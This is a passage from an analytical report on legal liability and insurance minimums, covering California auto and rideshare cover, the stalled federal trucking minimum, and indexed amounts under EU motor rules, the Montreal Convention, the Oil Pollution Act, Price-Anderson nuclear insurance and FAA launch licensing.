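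The 2035 step gave the lawyers more injury cover than their original bill had asked for and postponed the cost for more than twelve years. California limits legislators to twelve years in office, so almost nobody who voted for the bill will still be in the legislature when the step raises premiums. Insurers gain time to adjust their prices, and the law requires the commissioner to invite new rate applications before each change. Once a delayed increase is law, its supporters have the advantage that opponents of increases usually have, because stopping it would take a new bill.

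The second step is still a one-time increase, not indexation. If costs grow by 2.8% a year, the $30,000 minimum will lose about a quarter of its value by the end of 2034. The new $50,000 minimum will then buy about what $38,000 bought in 2025. Alaska already required minimums of 50/100/25 in 1989.

### A cut for rideshare companies

In 2025, California also passed a law, SB 371, reducing the insurance that companies such as Uber and Lyft must carry for passengers hurt by an uninsured or underinsured driver. The requirement fell from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per crash in January 2026. This insurance covers a company's own passengers when someone else is at fault, so it is not a liability minimum. The companies still need $1 million of liability cover for crashes that their drivers cause during a trip.

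Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's sponsor, defended the change partly by arguing that the original figure had never had much basis. According to a transcript published by CalMatters, he told a hearing that a committee analysis from a decade earlier had treated the right limits as "anybody's guess". Uber and Lyft supported the bill, which was part of a wider agreement that gave their drivers a way to unionise.

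The maximum for one badly injured passenger fell by 94%. Costs rising at 2.8% a year would take about a century to reduce the real value of a fixed amount that much. A few large companies paid for this cover and knew exactly what it cost them, while the passengers who might need it were as scattered as other crash victims. Under those conditions, opponents of a requirement can get the amount cut directly instead of waiting for inflation to erode it.

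### Is restraint a reasonable choice?

Many people need a car to get to work, and a higher minimum raises the price of driving legally. Most drivers who pay the higher price will never cause a serious crash. A legislator could reasonably prefer modest cover that nearly everyone buys to generous cover that some people can't afford, especially when the evidence is too weak to rule out that higher minimums slightly increase uninsured driving.

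Wisconsin in 2011 fits this view best, because premiums had risen sharply and legislators debated the costs in public. West Virginia's committee chose its lower figure after hearing from an agent whose customers were struggling to pay, and Kansas's subcommittee at least gathered evidence before rejecting the bill. Ohio does not fit, because a committee chairman denied the bill a hearing and the legislature never weighed affordability. The District's decision in 2026 counts against the view. High premiums and many uninsured drivers made the affordability objection strongest there, but the Council heard it and still raised the minimums.

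Affordability is also a better argument for a low minimum than for one that keeps falling in real value. If $25,000 was the right minimum in Kansas in 1981, the right minimum at the end of 2017 would have been about $65,600, unless drivers had become less able to pay. Hodge reported that wages had grown by 3.7% a year and consumer prices by about 2.7%, so a minimum that followed prices would have shrunk relative to wages. This doesn't prove that the cover would have stayed affordable, because premiums also depend on the number and cost of claims. But legislators who wanted to protect poor drivers could have checked, or offered them a cheaper policy as California does.

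With regular reviews, leaving the minimums unchanged would at least be a deliberate choice. The 2016 Kansas law provides for a committee to study the minimums starting in 2026 and at least every ten years after that. However, legislative leaders must authorise each study, and the committee can only recommend a change.

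## Why did a regulator with power to raise a minimum not use it?

Kansas law now provides for a regular study of the state's minimums, but only the legislature can change them. By contrast, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) can raise the federal trucking minimum without a new law. Congress set that minimum at $750,000 per crash for companies that haul general freight across state lines, and the agency has never raised it. It took a first step toward doing so in 2014 but gave up in 2017, saying it did not have enough data.

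### Congress wanted insurers to check on truckers

Federal minimums for truckers date from 1936, when regulators required $5,000 of cover for one person's injuries and $10,000 for all injuries in a crash. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 removed most barriers to starting a trucking company. Congress expected many small new firms with little money, and the Department of Transportation had too few staff to check them all. *Financial Responsibility Requirements for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Hymel, Lee and colleagues, 2013) explains that Congress wanted insurers to do some of this work. An insurer with a large sum at risk would have good reason to investigate a trucking company, and to charge it more or turn it away if it looked unsafe.

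In 1979 a national commission recommended a minimum of $1 million, or another amount high enough to make insurers carry out regular on-site inspections. It also wanted the minimum "to be updated regularly". Congress chose $750,000 for general freight and did not provide for automatic updates. Hymel and colleagues found no analysis explaining that figure. Truckers needed only $500,000 in coverage during a phase-in period. Congress extended that period, so the full amount took effect in January 1985.

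The inspection argument is a reason to keep the minimum up to date, apart from what victims need. An inspection pays for itself only if the insurer could lose much more than the inspection costs. Inspectors' wages rise over time, but the most an insurer can lose on a $750,000 policy does not. Hymel and colleagues suspected that insurers no longer had much incentive to look closely at companies with minimum cover, but had no direct evidence of this.

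### The Volpe Center's estimates

In 2012 Congress told the Department of Transportation to report every four years on whether the minimums were appropriate. Hymel and colleagues worked at the department's Volpe Center, and FMCSA paid for their study. They looked for what they call cost exporting, a form of the judgment-proof problem in which trucking companies leave victims to bear part of the cost of crashes.

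The $750,000 minimum is more than forty times the average claim against a general freight company, which was about $18,000. But most claims are small and a few are enormous, so Hymel and colleagues tried to count the truck-caused crashes that cost more than the minimum.

No one had a full list of claims by size. The top band in the insurers' data was "$1 million plus", so the researchers had to fit a curve to estimate the sizes of the largest claims. They also made separate estimates from reports of court cases and from two crash databases, using deaths as a sign that a crash was expensive.

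| Source | Crashes a year above the minimum | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' claims, 2005–10 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Court cases, 2010–11 | 28 | 0.08% |
| FMCSA crash records, 2010 | 59 | 0.17% |
| National crash estimates, 2009 | 23 | 0.13% |

The results are fairly close for such rough methods, at around 0.1% of crashes. But the share of crashes above the minimum depends on what counts as a cost. At the time, the department valued a life at $6.2 million for its own cost-benefit work, and by that measure almost every fatal crash caused by a truck would exceed the minimum. About 1% of large-truck crashes in 2023 were fatal, according to FMCSA's figures. If trucks were at fault in 30% of those, as Hymel and colleagues assume, about 0.3% of crashes would exceed the minimum before counting any severe injuries. Courts don't use the government's value of a life, so the share of legal claims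 above the minimum could be lower.

Even though so few crashes exceeded the minimum, Hymel and colleagues concluded that there was "preliminary justification" for raising it.

### How a minimum can cover 99.9% of crashes and still fail

The following invented example has the same average claim and the same share of crashes above the limit as the Volpe study.

| Crashes | Loss in each | Total loss | Paid with a $750,000 limit |
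|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | $5,000 | $45 million | $45 million |
| 950 | $60,000 | $57 million | $57 million |
| 40 | $700,000 | $28 million | $28 million |
| 10 | $5 million | $50 million | $7.5 million |
| 10,000 | $18,000 on average | $180 million | $137.5 million |

The minimum covers 99.9% of these crashes in full, but only 76% of the losses across all of them. In the ten worst crashes, it covers 15% of the losses, leaving the victims of each crash $4.25 million short.

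A regulator could not tell from the average claim or the share of crashes covered that unpaid losses had grown much worse. If the ten worst crashes cost $10 million each instead of $5 million, the average claim would rise only from $18,000 to $23,000, and the minimum would still cover 99.9% of crashes. But unpaid losses would more than double, from $42.5 million to $92.5 million.

Settlement data suggest that large claims account for much of the money trucking companies owe. The Trucking Alliance, a group of freight companies that favours higher minimums, collected 8,692 of its members' settlements from 2005 to 2011. According to FMCSA, if every company had held only the minimum cover, 42% of the money owed would have exceeded it. The members volunteered these figures, and companies with more assets probably attract larger claims, so 42% may be too high for the industry as a whole.

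Hymel and colleagues describe a crash in which a truck driver was fiddling with the radio and didn't notice that traffic had slowed. The truck killed two people and severely injured a third. The claims came to $8.4 million, but the company had $1 million of insurance. One victim's family received $350,000 of it and the other claimants received $650,000. The company agreed to pay a further $1.235 million over time, which brought the total to a little over a quarter of the claims. If the company had had no money of its own, the claimants would have received only the insurance money.

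### The rulemaking of 2014 to 2017

In November 2014 FMCSA published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for information that an agency can make before it proposes a rule. The agency asked whether to raise the minimums and by how much. It received 2,181 comments, but many were little help. About 120, including a petition with 11,366 signatures, supported an increase without giving any substantial reason, and about 145 opposed one without giving any.

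FMCSA withdrew the notice in June 2017. In the Federal Register (2017), it explained that "the Agency does not have sufficient data or information to support further rulemaking." It called the evidence in the comments "anecdotal and hypothetical". In particular, it could not work out

- how much premiums would rise
- how much more capital insurers would have to hold
- how much crash victims would gain.

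FMCSA needed these figures because federal agencies must do a full cost-benefit analysis for any rule with an economic impact of more than $100 million a year. About 246,000 general freight companies were under the federal minimum in 2012, so an average cost of about $400 a year for each would have reached that threshold. In 2015 Congress had also told the agency to consider several things before raising the freight minimum, including how often claims in fatal crashes exceeded the current amount, which the agency could not find out.

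These rules put the burden of proof entirely on anyone who wants a change. FMCSA would need a full study of costs and benefits even to restore the value the minimum had in 1985. The power to raise a minimum is therefore much less useful than it seems if the regulator must first prove that each increase is worthwhile.

Lack of data may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. In January 2017 President Trump had ordered agencies to find two existing rules to repeal for every new one, which made any costly new rule harder to issue. FMCSA could also have made at least a rough estimate of the cost. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group, had published figures from insurers in which 0.73% of claims exceeded $1 million and 0.31% exceeded $2 million. If an insurer raises a policy's limit from $1 million to $2 million, it pays an extra $1 million on each claim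 above $2 million and up to $1 million more on each claim between the two amounts. The average claim therefore rises by between $3,100 (0.31% of $1 million) and $7,300 (0.73%), which is 17% to 41% of the Volpe Center's $18,000 average.

This estimate relies on trade group data that came from only two insurers and covered only heavy trucks, and it assumes that victims and their lawyers would not ask for more once the limit rose. It gives a range for only one of the costs, so it falls well short of the systematic analysis that FMCSA said it had to do.

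### Why the claims data are missing

FMCSA wants anonymised records of what each injured person claimed and received. In its 2026 report to Congress, quoted in Overdrive's *Liability insurance hike?* (2026), the agency said it had tried using its legal powers and asking insurers to volunteer the records, but neither had worked. It had made a similar complaint in 2022.

FMCSA gives two main reasons: many lawsuits end in confidential settlements, and insurers treat their claims records as commercial property. Insurers sometimes let outsiders see the records on the insurers' terms. The American Trucking Associations, a trade group, got its figures under nondisclosure agreements, so the public has its percentages but cannot check them against the claims.

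Even complete payment records would understate victims' losses, because insurers stop paying at the policy limit. The victims whom the minimum fails worst are also the least likely to appear in court records. Hymel and colleagues point out that lawyers take a case through a long trial only when there is insurance or other money to collect. A victim badly injured by a company with minimum cover and no assets will therefore usually settle.

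To measure the shortfall, FMCSA would need victims' medical bills, lost earnings and the payments they received. It would also need each company's policy limit, because a $750,000 policy may have capped a payment of exactly that amount, but a $5 million policy would not have. Congress could require insurers to report this information when they close a claim. Texas has collected data on closed claims from insurers, and Hymel and colleagues considered its database among other sources.

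### The 2026 figures

FMCSA's 2026 report compares the minimums that took effect in 1985 with what they would have been in 2024 if they had kept up with core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy.

| Type of company | Minimum since 1985 | Adjusted for core prices | Adjusted for medical prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| General freight | $750,000 | $2.2 million | $3.7 million |
| Small buses | $1.5 million | $4.4 million | $7.5 million |
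| Large buses and the most hazardous cargo | $5 million | $14.6 million | $24.8 million |

Core prices rose by 2.8% a year over this period and medical prices by 4.2%. The freight minimum had therefore kept 34% of its original value when adjusted for core prices and 20% when adjusted for medical prices.

Supporters of an increase often use a higher figure. García (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois*, puts the medical equivalent at $5.8 million in 2025. Most of the difference comes from the starting year. García counts from 1980, when Congress chose the amount, and FMCSA counts from 1985, when truckers first had to carry that much insurance. The two figures imply that medical prices rose by about half in those five years. Counting from 1980 better measures what Congress intended, while FMCSA's figure shows how far the requirement's value has fallen since it was fully in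 force.

A third number in the report, the median "nuclear" verdict against companies, is much less useful because it counts only very large verdicts, usually those over $10 million. According to FMCSA, it rose from $21 million in 2020 to $51 million in 2024. FreightWaves' *FMCSA spotlights trucking's multi-million dollar insurance gap* compares this with the minimum and concludes that $750,000 covers less than 1.5% of a median major award. If juries awarded $100,000 to each of a thousand people, and $20 million, $51 million and $90 million to three others, the median award would be $100,000, but the median nuclear verdict would be $51 million. The figure also covers companies of every kind, and the industries with the largest such verdicts in 2024 included drinks, films and fertilisers.

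The trucking industry's research institute studied 600 trucking cases from 2006 to 2018 and found that, among jury awards over $1 million, the median was $1.75 million. This is a better comparison, but it still excludes smaller awards and settled cases. Neither figure is a good guide to what the minimum should be.

The report also shows that conditions have changed since the Volpe study. Hymel and colleagues thought that political pressure had faded because insurance was cheap and crashes were becoming rarer. A $1 million policy cost about $5,300 per truck in 1985 and $4,600 in 2010, before adjusting for inflation, and deaths in truck crashes fell by 44% between 1980 and 2009. Both trends have since reversed. Premiums rose from 7.4 cents a mile in 2015 to 10.2 cents in 2024, faster than inflation. Large-truck crashes killed 5,218 people in 2024, 30% more than a decade earlier, according to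 Streetsblog USA (2026). *Rising liability claim costs squeeze trucking insurers, TransUnion says* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that crashes have recently become less frequent again, but that claim costs are rising faster than the number of claims is falling.

Rising premiums give truckers a stronger reason to resist an increase, just as the case for one becomes easier to see.

### The $5 million bill

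Congress can raise the minimum without a cost-benefit analysis, and some members have been trying to since 2013. They came closest in 2021, when the House passed a highway bill that included a $2 million minimum. Mike Bost, an Illinois Republican, had tried to remove it in committee but lost 38 to 30, as Overdrive reported. The Senate's version, which had no increase, became law, according to Land Line's *Minimum liability insurance* (2024).

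The latest attempt is the *Fair Compensation for Truck Crash Victims Act* (2026), which Jesús "Chuy" García, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in April with five co-sponsors. It would raise the freight minimum to $5 million, an amount between FMCSA's medical figure and the one calculated from 1980, and adjust it every five years for medical inflation. The adjustment would matter more in the long run because it would keep the minimum rising without FMCSA having to prove anything.

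Small trucking companies are the main opponents of a higher minimum. Their association, OOIDA, considers the current minimum enough in 99.4% of cases, according to its publication Land Line. That may well be true, but as the example of 10,000 crashes shows, we can learn little from that percentage about the victims with the largest losses. Mike Collins, a Republican congressman who owns a trucking company, argued that 98% of trucking companies have ten trucks or fewer and are "not even valued at $5 million". Whether such companies can afford the premiums is a serious concern. But companies worth so little may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause, which is the judgment-proof problem and the reason for making them buy insurance.

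OOIDA estimated that even a $2 million minimum could at least double a small trucker's annual premium, from $10,000 to $20,000, according to Tank Transport's *OOIDA Opposes Motor Carrier Insurance Adjustment*. The trade group's claims data suggest a much smaller increase of 17–41%. Most truckers already hold $1 million in coverage, so they would pay only for the second million. OOIDA could still be right about some of its members, because insurers may charge new or very small companies much more for higher limits, and claims have grown since those data were collected. A $5 million minimum would raise premiums further.

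*OOIDA renews efforts to stop another minimum insurance bill* (Schremmer, 2024) reports that the association also told its members there is "absolutely no data" showing that higher minimums improve safety. FMCSA offers no direct evidence either. The Texas drilling rule is encouraging, but insurers there could see each driller's safety record, whereas unsafe trucking companies sometimes hide theirs by closing and reopening under a new name. OOIDA's vice-president argued that higher premiums could even make trucking less safe, because some owners would spend less on maintenance. An insurer could prevent this only if it inspected the trucks it insured.

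In May 2026 García offered the same proposal as an amendment to a large highway bill. Two days before the committee met, OOIDA had written to the committee's leaders that it strongly supported the bill but that adding a higher minimum "would unfortunately threaten our support for the overall bill" (*Truckers Support the BUILD America 250 Act*, 2026). This gave the leaders a good reason to keep the amendment out. García withdrew it without a vote, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250*. The committee then approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2026).

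García's reasons for withdrawing the amendment are not on record, but members often withdraw amendments they expect to lose. The withdrawal meant that nobody on the committee had to vote for or against a minimum set in 1980. The highway bill had still not become law in November, when *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) urged Congress to write a new one after the elections. If Congress does, supporters of a higher minimum will have another chance to add one, and the committee will have many new members.

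## Which liability requirements have kept pace, and how?

FMCSA may raise the trucking minimum, but no law requires it to. Some other laws require an official body to update an amount on a fixed schedule, and most of those amounts have roughly kept up with consumer prices. These laws include European rules on motor insurance minimums, American rules on oil spills and nuclear accidents, and an international treaty on air travel. For each American space launch, a regulator instead estimates the possible harm and sets the amount to match.

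### Motor insurance in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* requires every member country to make drivers carry at least €1.3 million of cover for property damage. For injuries, a country can require either €1.3 million for each injured person or €6.45 million for each accident, however many people are hurt. If one victim needs €3 million of lifelong care, the per-accident minimum covers all of it, but the per-person minimum covers less than half. If ten people lose €1 million each, the per-person minimum covers the full €10 million, but the per-accident minimum leaves them €3.55 million short. Countries can also require more than the directive does.

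The European minimum for injuries was once €350,000. Liability Risk and Insurance's *EC proposes changes to motor insurance* reported a plan to raise it to €1 million and adjust it for inflation every five years. Only Italy, Ireland, Spain, Greece and Portugal would have had to change their laws, because the other members already required at least that much. That probably made a large increase easier to agree on than it would be in an American state. After a review in 2015, the minimum stood at €1.22 million per victim, according to the European Commission (2016).

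Under the current rule, the Commission reviews the amounts every five years, counting from 22 December 2021 for all countries, against the EU's harmonised index of consumer prices. It then has six months to adopt new amounts through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. Before 2021, countries counted the five years from different dates, so their minimums diverged.

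The first review under this rule is due on 22 December 2026, and the new amounts could come as late as June 2027. Minimums lose more value during such a delay when inflation is high. Euro-area prices rose by 8.4% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023, according to International Monetary Fund data in IATA's *Montreal Convention* (2024), a memo from the airlines' trade association. The minimum would have had to rise to about €1.49 million to keep up with those two years alone, but people hurt before the new amounts arrive can still count on only €1.3 million.

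### Air travel

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs what airlines owe passengers on most international flights. Its text (available on Latvia's legislation site, Likumi.lv) originally made an airline strictly liable for the first 100,000 "special drawing rights" of harm when a passenger died or was hurt. A special drawing right is an International Monetary Fund unit based on a basket of major currencies. Above that amount, the airline still owes the full loss unless it can prove that it was not negligent or that somebody else was entirely to blame. The threshold therefore does not cap what an injured passenger can recover, although the convention does cap payments for delays, baggage and cargo.

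Every five years the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, works out how much prices have risen in the countries whose currencies make up the basket, weighting each currency by its share. In 2022, for example, the dollar had a weight of 43% and American inflation was 8.0%, which contributed 3.4 percentage points. Adding the euro, yen, pound and yuan brings the total to about 7%. If inflation since the last revision exceeds 10%, ICAO notifies member countries of new limits, which take effect six months later unless a majority of them object within the first three months.

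| Review | Inflation found | Strict liability amount afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First, in effect December 2009 | 13.1% | 113,100 |
| Second | Too low for a change | 113,100 |
| Third, in effect December 2019 | 13.9% | 128,821 |
| Fourth, in effect December 2024 | 17.9% | 151,880 |

ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) gives the latest official figure. It was worth about $202,500 when ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) announced the change.

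The 10% threshold avoids frequent small changes, and inflation below it carries over to the next review. But the limits did not rise between 2009 and 2019, and the 2024 increase was already a year out of date when it took effect because it used prices only up to 2023.

The convention is much less specific about insurance, requiring countries to make their airlines hold "adequate insurance" without setting an amount. The US rule, *Aircraft Accident Liability Insurance* in the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from 1981 and requires cover of $300,000 per passenger, which is not indexed to inflation. If the strict liability amount grows by 2.8% a year and exchange rates hold steady, it will pass $300,000 around 2040. An airline with minimum cover could then owe more per passenger than its insurance would pay, even if it had done nothing wrong. Large airlines usually buy far more than the minimum,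 so the gap would matter mainly for small ones.

### Oil spills

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes the owner or operator of a ship strictly liable for cleaning up a spill and paying for the damage, up to a limit. The limit does not apply in some cases, such as gross negligence, and a federal fund can pay costs above the limit. The act requires the government to adjust the limits at least every three years for significant increases in consumer prices. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for updating limits of liability* treats a rise of 3% as significant.

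The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* (2022) shows how the agency adjusts liability limits for inflation. It divides the latest annual price index by the one it used last time, multiplies the old limit by the result and rounds to the nearest $100. The index had risen 7.91%, from 251.107 to 270.970. For a large double-hulled tanker, the limit rose from $2,300 to $2,500 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume), or $21.5 million if that is greater. The limit for a tanker of 60,000 gross tons therefore rose from $138 million to $150 million.

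Rounding has a large effect on the per-ton amounts. The limit for most ships other than tankers rose 8.3%, from $1,200 to $1,300 a ton. If prices had risen by 4%, the limit would have come to $1,248 and been rounded back down to $1,200.

The Coast Guard has often missed its deadline. It first adjusted the limits for ships in 2009, nineteen years after the act passed, although Congress had raised them itself in 2006. It made further adjustments in 2015, 2019 and 2022. Another adjustment was due around the end of 2025, but the Coast Guard does not seem to have made it.

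The limit for onshore facilities such as pipelines went even longer without an adjustment. It stayed at the original $350 million until 2015, when the Coast Guard raised it under authority granted by an executive order. It is now $725.7 million, almost exactly $350 million adjusted for consumer prices from 1990 to 2021. The adjustments restored the limit's full value, but only for later spills. In the 25 years before the first adjustment, inflation reduced the real amount a polluter could owe and left the fund to cover more of the cost of any large spill.

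Owners of most larger ships also need a certificate of financial responsibility from the Coast Guard. To get one, an owner has to show that it could pay up to the liability limit, usually through a guarantee from an insurer. When the limit rises, the amount the owner must show it can pay should rise too. The Coast Guard did not expect the 2022 increase to raise the premiums guarantors charge, and estimated that the increase would affect at most three ships a year.

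### How nuclear plants insure one another

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides money for members of the public harmed by an accident at a nuclear power plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the act encouraged private investment in nuclear power by capping how much a plant's owner could owe. Owners must provide the money in two layers.

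Primary insurance is an ordinary liability policy that now pays up to $500 million for each nuclear plant site. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) explains that an owner must buy the maximum that insurers will sell. The law doesn't tie this amount to prices. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raises the requirement when insurers offer more. It last did so in January 2024, when the amount rose from $450 million, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Increases Required Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023).

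The second layer consists of retrospective premiums, which owners pay only after an accident that costs more than the primary insurance covers. The owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service describes this arrangement as a form of self-insurance by the industry.

If an accident does $4 billion of damage, the plant's insurer pays the first $500 million and the owners of 95 reactors split the other $3.5 billion, at about $36.8 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors in other states therefore owes $368 million for an accident it had no part in. It can pay over two years, because the law also caps each reactor's annual payment.

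Nobody has to set this money aside in advance. That keeps the system cheap, but victims depend on the owners being solvent after an accident. A bad enough accident might lead regulators to shut similar reactors, cutting their owners' income just when the payments were due.

Sharing the cost gives each nuclear plant owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the industry inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once showed a plant's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warnings the plant's managers had ignored, and two senior executives lost their jobs. Trout attributes the industry's success at regulating itself to peer pressure, the threat of government action and the fact that all plants suffer when the public loses trust in one.

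The retrospective premium may add little to these pressures. If the chance of a severe accident somewhere in the country were one in 1,000 each year, the premium's expected cost to an owner would be $158,000 per reactor per year. Careful and careless owners also pay the same charge, so it does not reward safety at an individual plant. Primary insurance is better suited to that, because the insurer has its own money at stake and sends engineers to inspect.

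### How the nuclear amounts have changed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must adjust the retrospective premium for changes in consumer prices at least every five years. The amounts below come from 2003 Federal Register notices, the Congressional Research Service's 2018 report and the Commission's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023).

| | 2003 | End of 2018 | 2024 |
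|---|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance per site | $300 million | $450 million | $500 million |
| Retrospective premium per reactor | $95.8 million | $131.1 million | $158.0 million |
| Most an owner pays per reactor in a year | $10 million | $20.5 million | $24.7 million |
| Years to collect the full premium | 9.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Both layers kept up well. The premium rose by 65% between 2003 and 2023, the same as consumer prices. Primary insurance rose by 67% between the start of 2003 and the start of 2024, while prices rose by about 70%. Primary insurance kept up partly by luck, since the amount depends on how much risk insurers want to take and could fall if they lost interest in nuclear power.

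The notice announcing the 2023 increase wrongly gives the rise in prices as 24.44%. The new premium is only 20.6% higher than the old one, which matches the rise in the price index between May 2018, the month used for the previous adjustment, and April 2023. So the Commission seems to have calculated the premium correctly despite the error in the notice.

Payment can take longer when a law indexes one number but not another. In 2003 the total premium rose with prices but the annual limit stayed at $10 million, so owners would have owed more and taken longer to pay it. Congress fixed this in 2005 by requiring the Commission to adjust both. According to Morgan Lewis' *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023), the annual limit protects owners from too heavy a burden but could slow payments to the public. With 95 reactors, the limit allows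 about $2.35 billion in payments a year.

### Is the nuclear money enough?

The law allows a 5% surcharge on the retrospective premiums. With *n* reactors, a premium of *r* and primary insurance of *P*, the total available for an accident is

*P* + 1.05 × *n* × *r*.

For 95 reactors, the total is $500 million + 1.05 × 95 × $158.026 million, or about $16.3 billion, matching the Congressional Research Service's (2025) figure. Each reactor that joins or leaves the scheme changes the total by $166 million.

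The total has grown more slowly than the premium because fewer reactors now contribute. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99* put the total at $10.7 billion when the scheme had 103 reactors and the premium was $95.8 million. Since then, the total has risen by 52% and the premium by 65%. Having fewer reactors lowers the total without making an accident at one of them less costly. In real terms, the public has about 8% less protection than it had then, even though the Commission adjusted the premium for inflation as the law required.

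This amount would easily cover an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs. It would fall far short of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which Japan's government estimated in 2016 at ¥21.5 trillion, about $187 billion at the time. Some ¥8 trillion of this was for dismantling the plant, which public liability cover would not pay for. The American scheme could pay about a seventh of the other ¥13.5 trillion (about $117 billion), which was for compensation, decontamination and soil storage.

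A worst-case accident could cost even more. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, estimated in 1982 that an extreme accident at the Indian Point plant near New York City could do up to $314 billion of damage in 1980 dollars. That estimate was for a very large release of radiation in very unfavourable weather, and later federal research suggested that releases would be smaller and slower. Actual costs would depend on the wind, the number of people nearby and how much land the government decided to clean up, so these estimates are not forecasts. But they show that the scheme covers a moderate accident and only a small part of a disaster.

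The owners owe nothing beyond $16.3 billion. The act says Congress will "thoroughly review" the accident and decide what else to do, but it does not guarantee victims any money or name a source for it.

### Space launches

A company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA estimates the "maximum probable loss" from the launch, and the company has to show, usually by buying insurance, that it could pay that much. For harm to the public, the FAA's regulations define the maximum probable loss as the largest loss with at least a one in ten million chance of happening. For damage to government property, the threshold is one in 100,000.

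Suppose the FAA's analysts estimate that a launch has a one in 100,000 chance of doing more than $20 million of harm to the public, a one in ten million chance of doing more than $180 million, and a one in a billion chance of doing more than $900 million. The company needs $180 million of cover for claims by the public. If it switches to a larger rocket or a route over more houses, the estimate and the requirement both rise.

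The law caps this amount at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for government property, or less if insurers don't offer that much at a reasonable price. Congress set these caps in 1988 and did not index them to inflation, so by 2026 their real value had fallen to a little over a third of what it was.

Congress indexed the government's share of launch liability to inflation, but not the $500 million ceiling on the insurance a company must carry. If claims by the public exceed the required insurance, the government can pay up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, provided that Congress approves the money. Most requirements have been well below $500 million, so the fixed ceiling has mattered less than its age suggests, but it will matter more as rockets get larger.

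### What makes an adjustment happen

| Amount | What prompts a change | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| European motor minimum | Five years pass | European Commission | The old amount stays |
| Air travel limits | Five years pass and prices are up more than 10% | ICAO | The old limit stays |
| Oil spill limits | Three years pass and prices are up 3% | Coast Guard, or the Interior Department for offshore facilities | The old limit stays |
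| Nuclear primary insurance | Insurers offer more | Insurers, then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The old amount stays |
| Nuclear retrospective premium | Five years pass | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The old premium stays |
| Launch insurance | A company applies for a licence | FAA | The launch can't go ahead |

In the first five rows, nothing changes until somebody publishes a new figure. The oil spill limits show that a legal duty to publish one isn't always enough.

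Launch licensing has a stronger safeguard against delay. A company can't fly until the FAA has set the required amount of liability coverage, so the company has a strong reason to press for a decision. That pressure doesn't apply to the $500 million ceiling, which only Congress can change.

The air travel rule addresses a different problem, which is that inaction can block an increase. Once ICAO announces an increase, it goes ahead unless a majority of countries object, so a country that does nothing has in effect accepted it. In American legislatures, by contrast, an increase needs a majority in favor.

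Once Congress has required increases for inflation under a fixed formula, a regulator, unlike FMCSA, also doesn't have to justify each increase with a cost-benefit analysis. The 2023 increase in the nuclear premium added about $2.6 billion to what the industry might owe after an accident, and the White House budget office classed it as a major rule. Yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared no cost-benefit analysis and asked for no public comments, explaining that the law dictated the calculation, so comments could not have changed the result. The Coast Guard gave the same reason for skipping public comment in 2022.

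Robinette and Wachtel recommend regular reviews of motor minimums, and Kansas law now provides for them, but a legislature can still leave the amount unchanged.

### Minimum security and caps on liability

Some of these amounts are minimums that an injurer must be able to pay, and others are caps on what it can owe. Raising a minimum makes more money available to victims, but raising a cap helps them only if the injurer can pay the extra amount it owes.

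| Activity | Security the law requires | Most the injurer can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in the EU | €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident | The directive sets no cap |
| Shipping oil in American waters | Proof of ability to pay up to the cap | An indexed amount per ton, with exceptions |
| International flights | "Adequate insurance" | No cap for death or injury |
| American nuclear power | $500 million of insurance, plus retrospective premiums | About $16.3 billion across the industry |
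| American space launches | Maximum probable loss, up to $500 million | No cap, but the government may pay part |

Under the Oil Pollution Act, a company that runs an onshore oil facility, such as a pipeline, can owe up to $725.7 million for a spill but does not have to prove that it could pay. Because of the judgment-proof problem, indexing the cap may make no difference for a small company, which would go bankrupt long before its liability reached the cap.

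A liability cap partly benefits the injurer. Trout defends the cap on nuclear liability because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. A cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, can therefore leave victims better off than unlimited liability with no insurance. Trout adds that insurers would charge prohibitive premiums without a cap, and recommends a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers.

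The argument depends on how high the cap is. At $16.3 billion, the nuclear cap is far more than most single plants could pay, so it fits Trout's description. But after an accident as large as Fukushima, some of the largest owners might be able to pay more than their share of the premiums, in which case the cap would protect them at the victims' expense.

### What a price index leaves out

A price index tracks the cost of putting right a fixed amount of harm, so it does not rise when an activity grows and an accident would hurt more people. Suppose an accident today would do $100 million of harm and the minimum covers all of it. If prices rise by 3% a year and the number of people an accident would hurt grows by 10% a year, then after ten years the indexed minimum is $134 million but the harm is $349 million. The coverage ratio has fallen to 39%, even though the minimum rose in line with prices.

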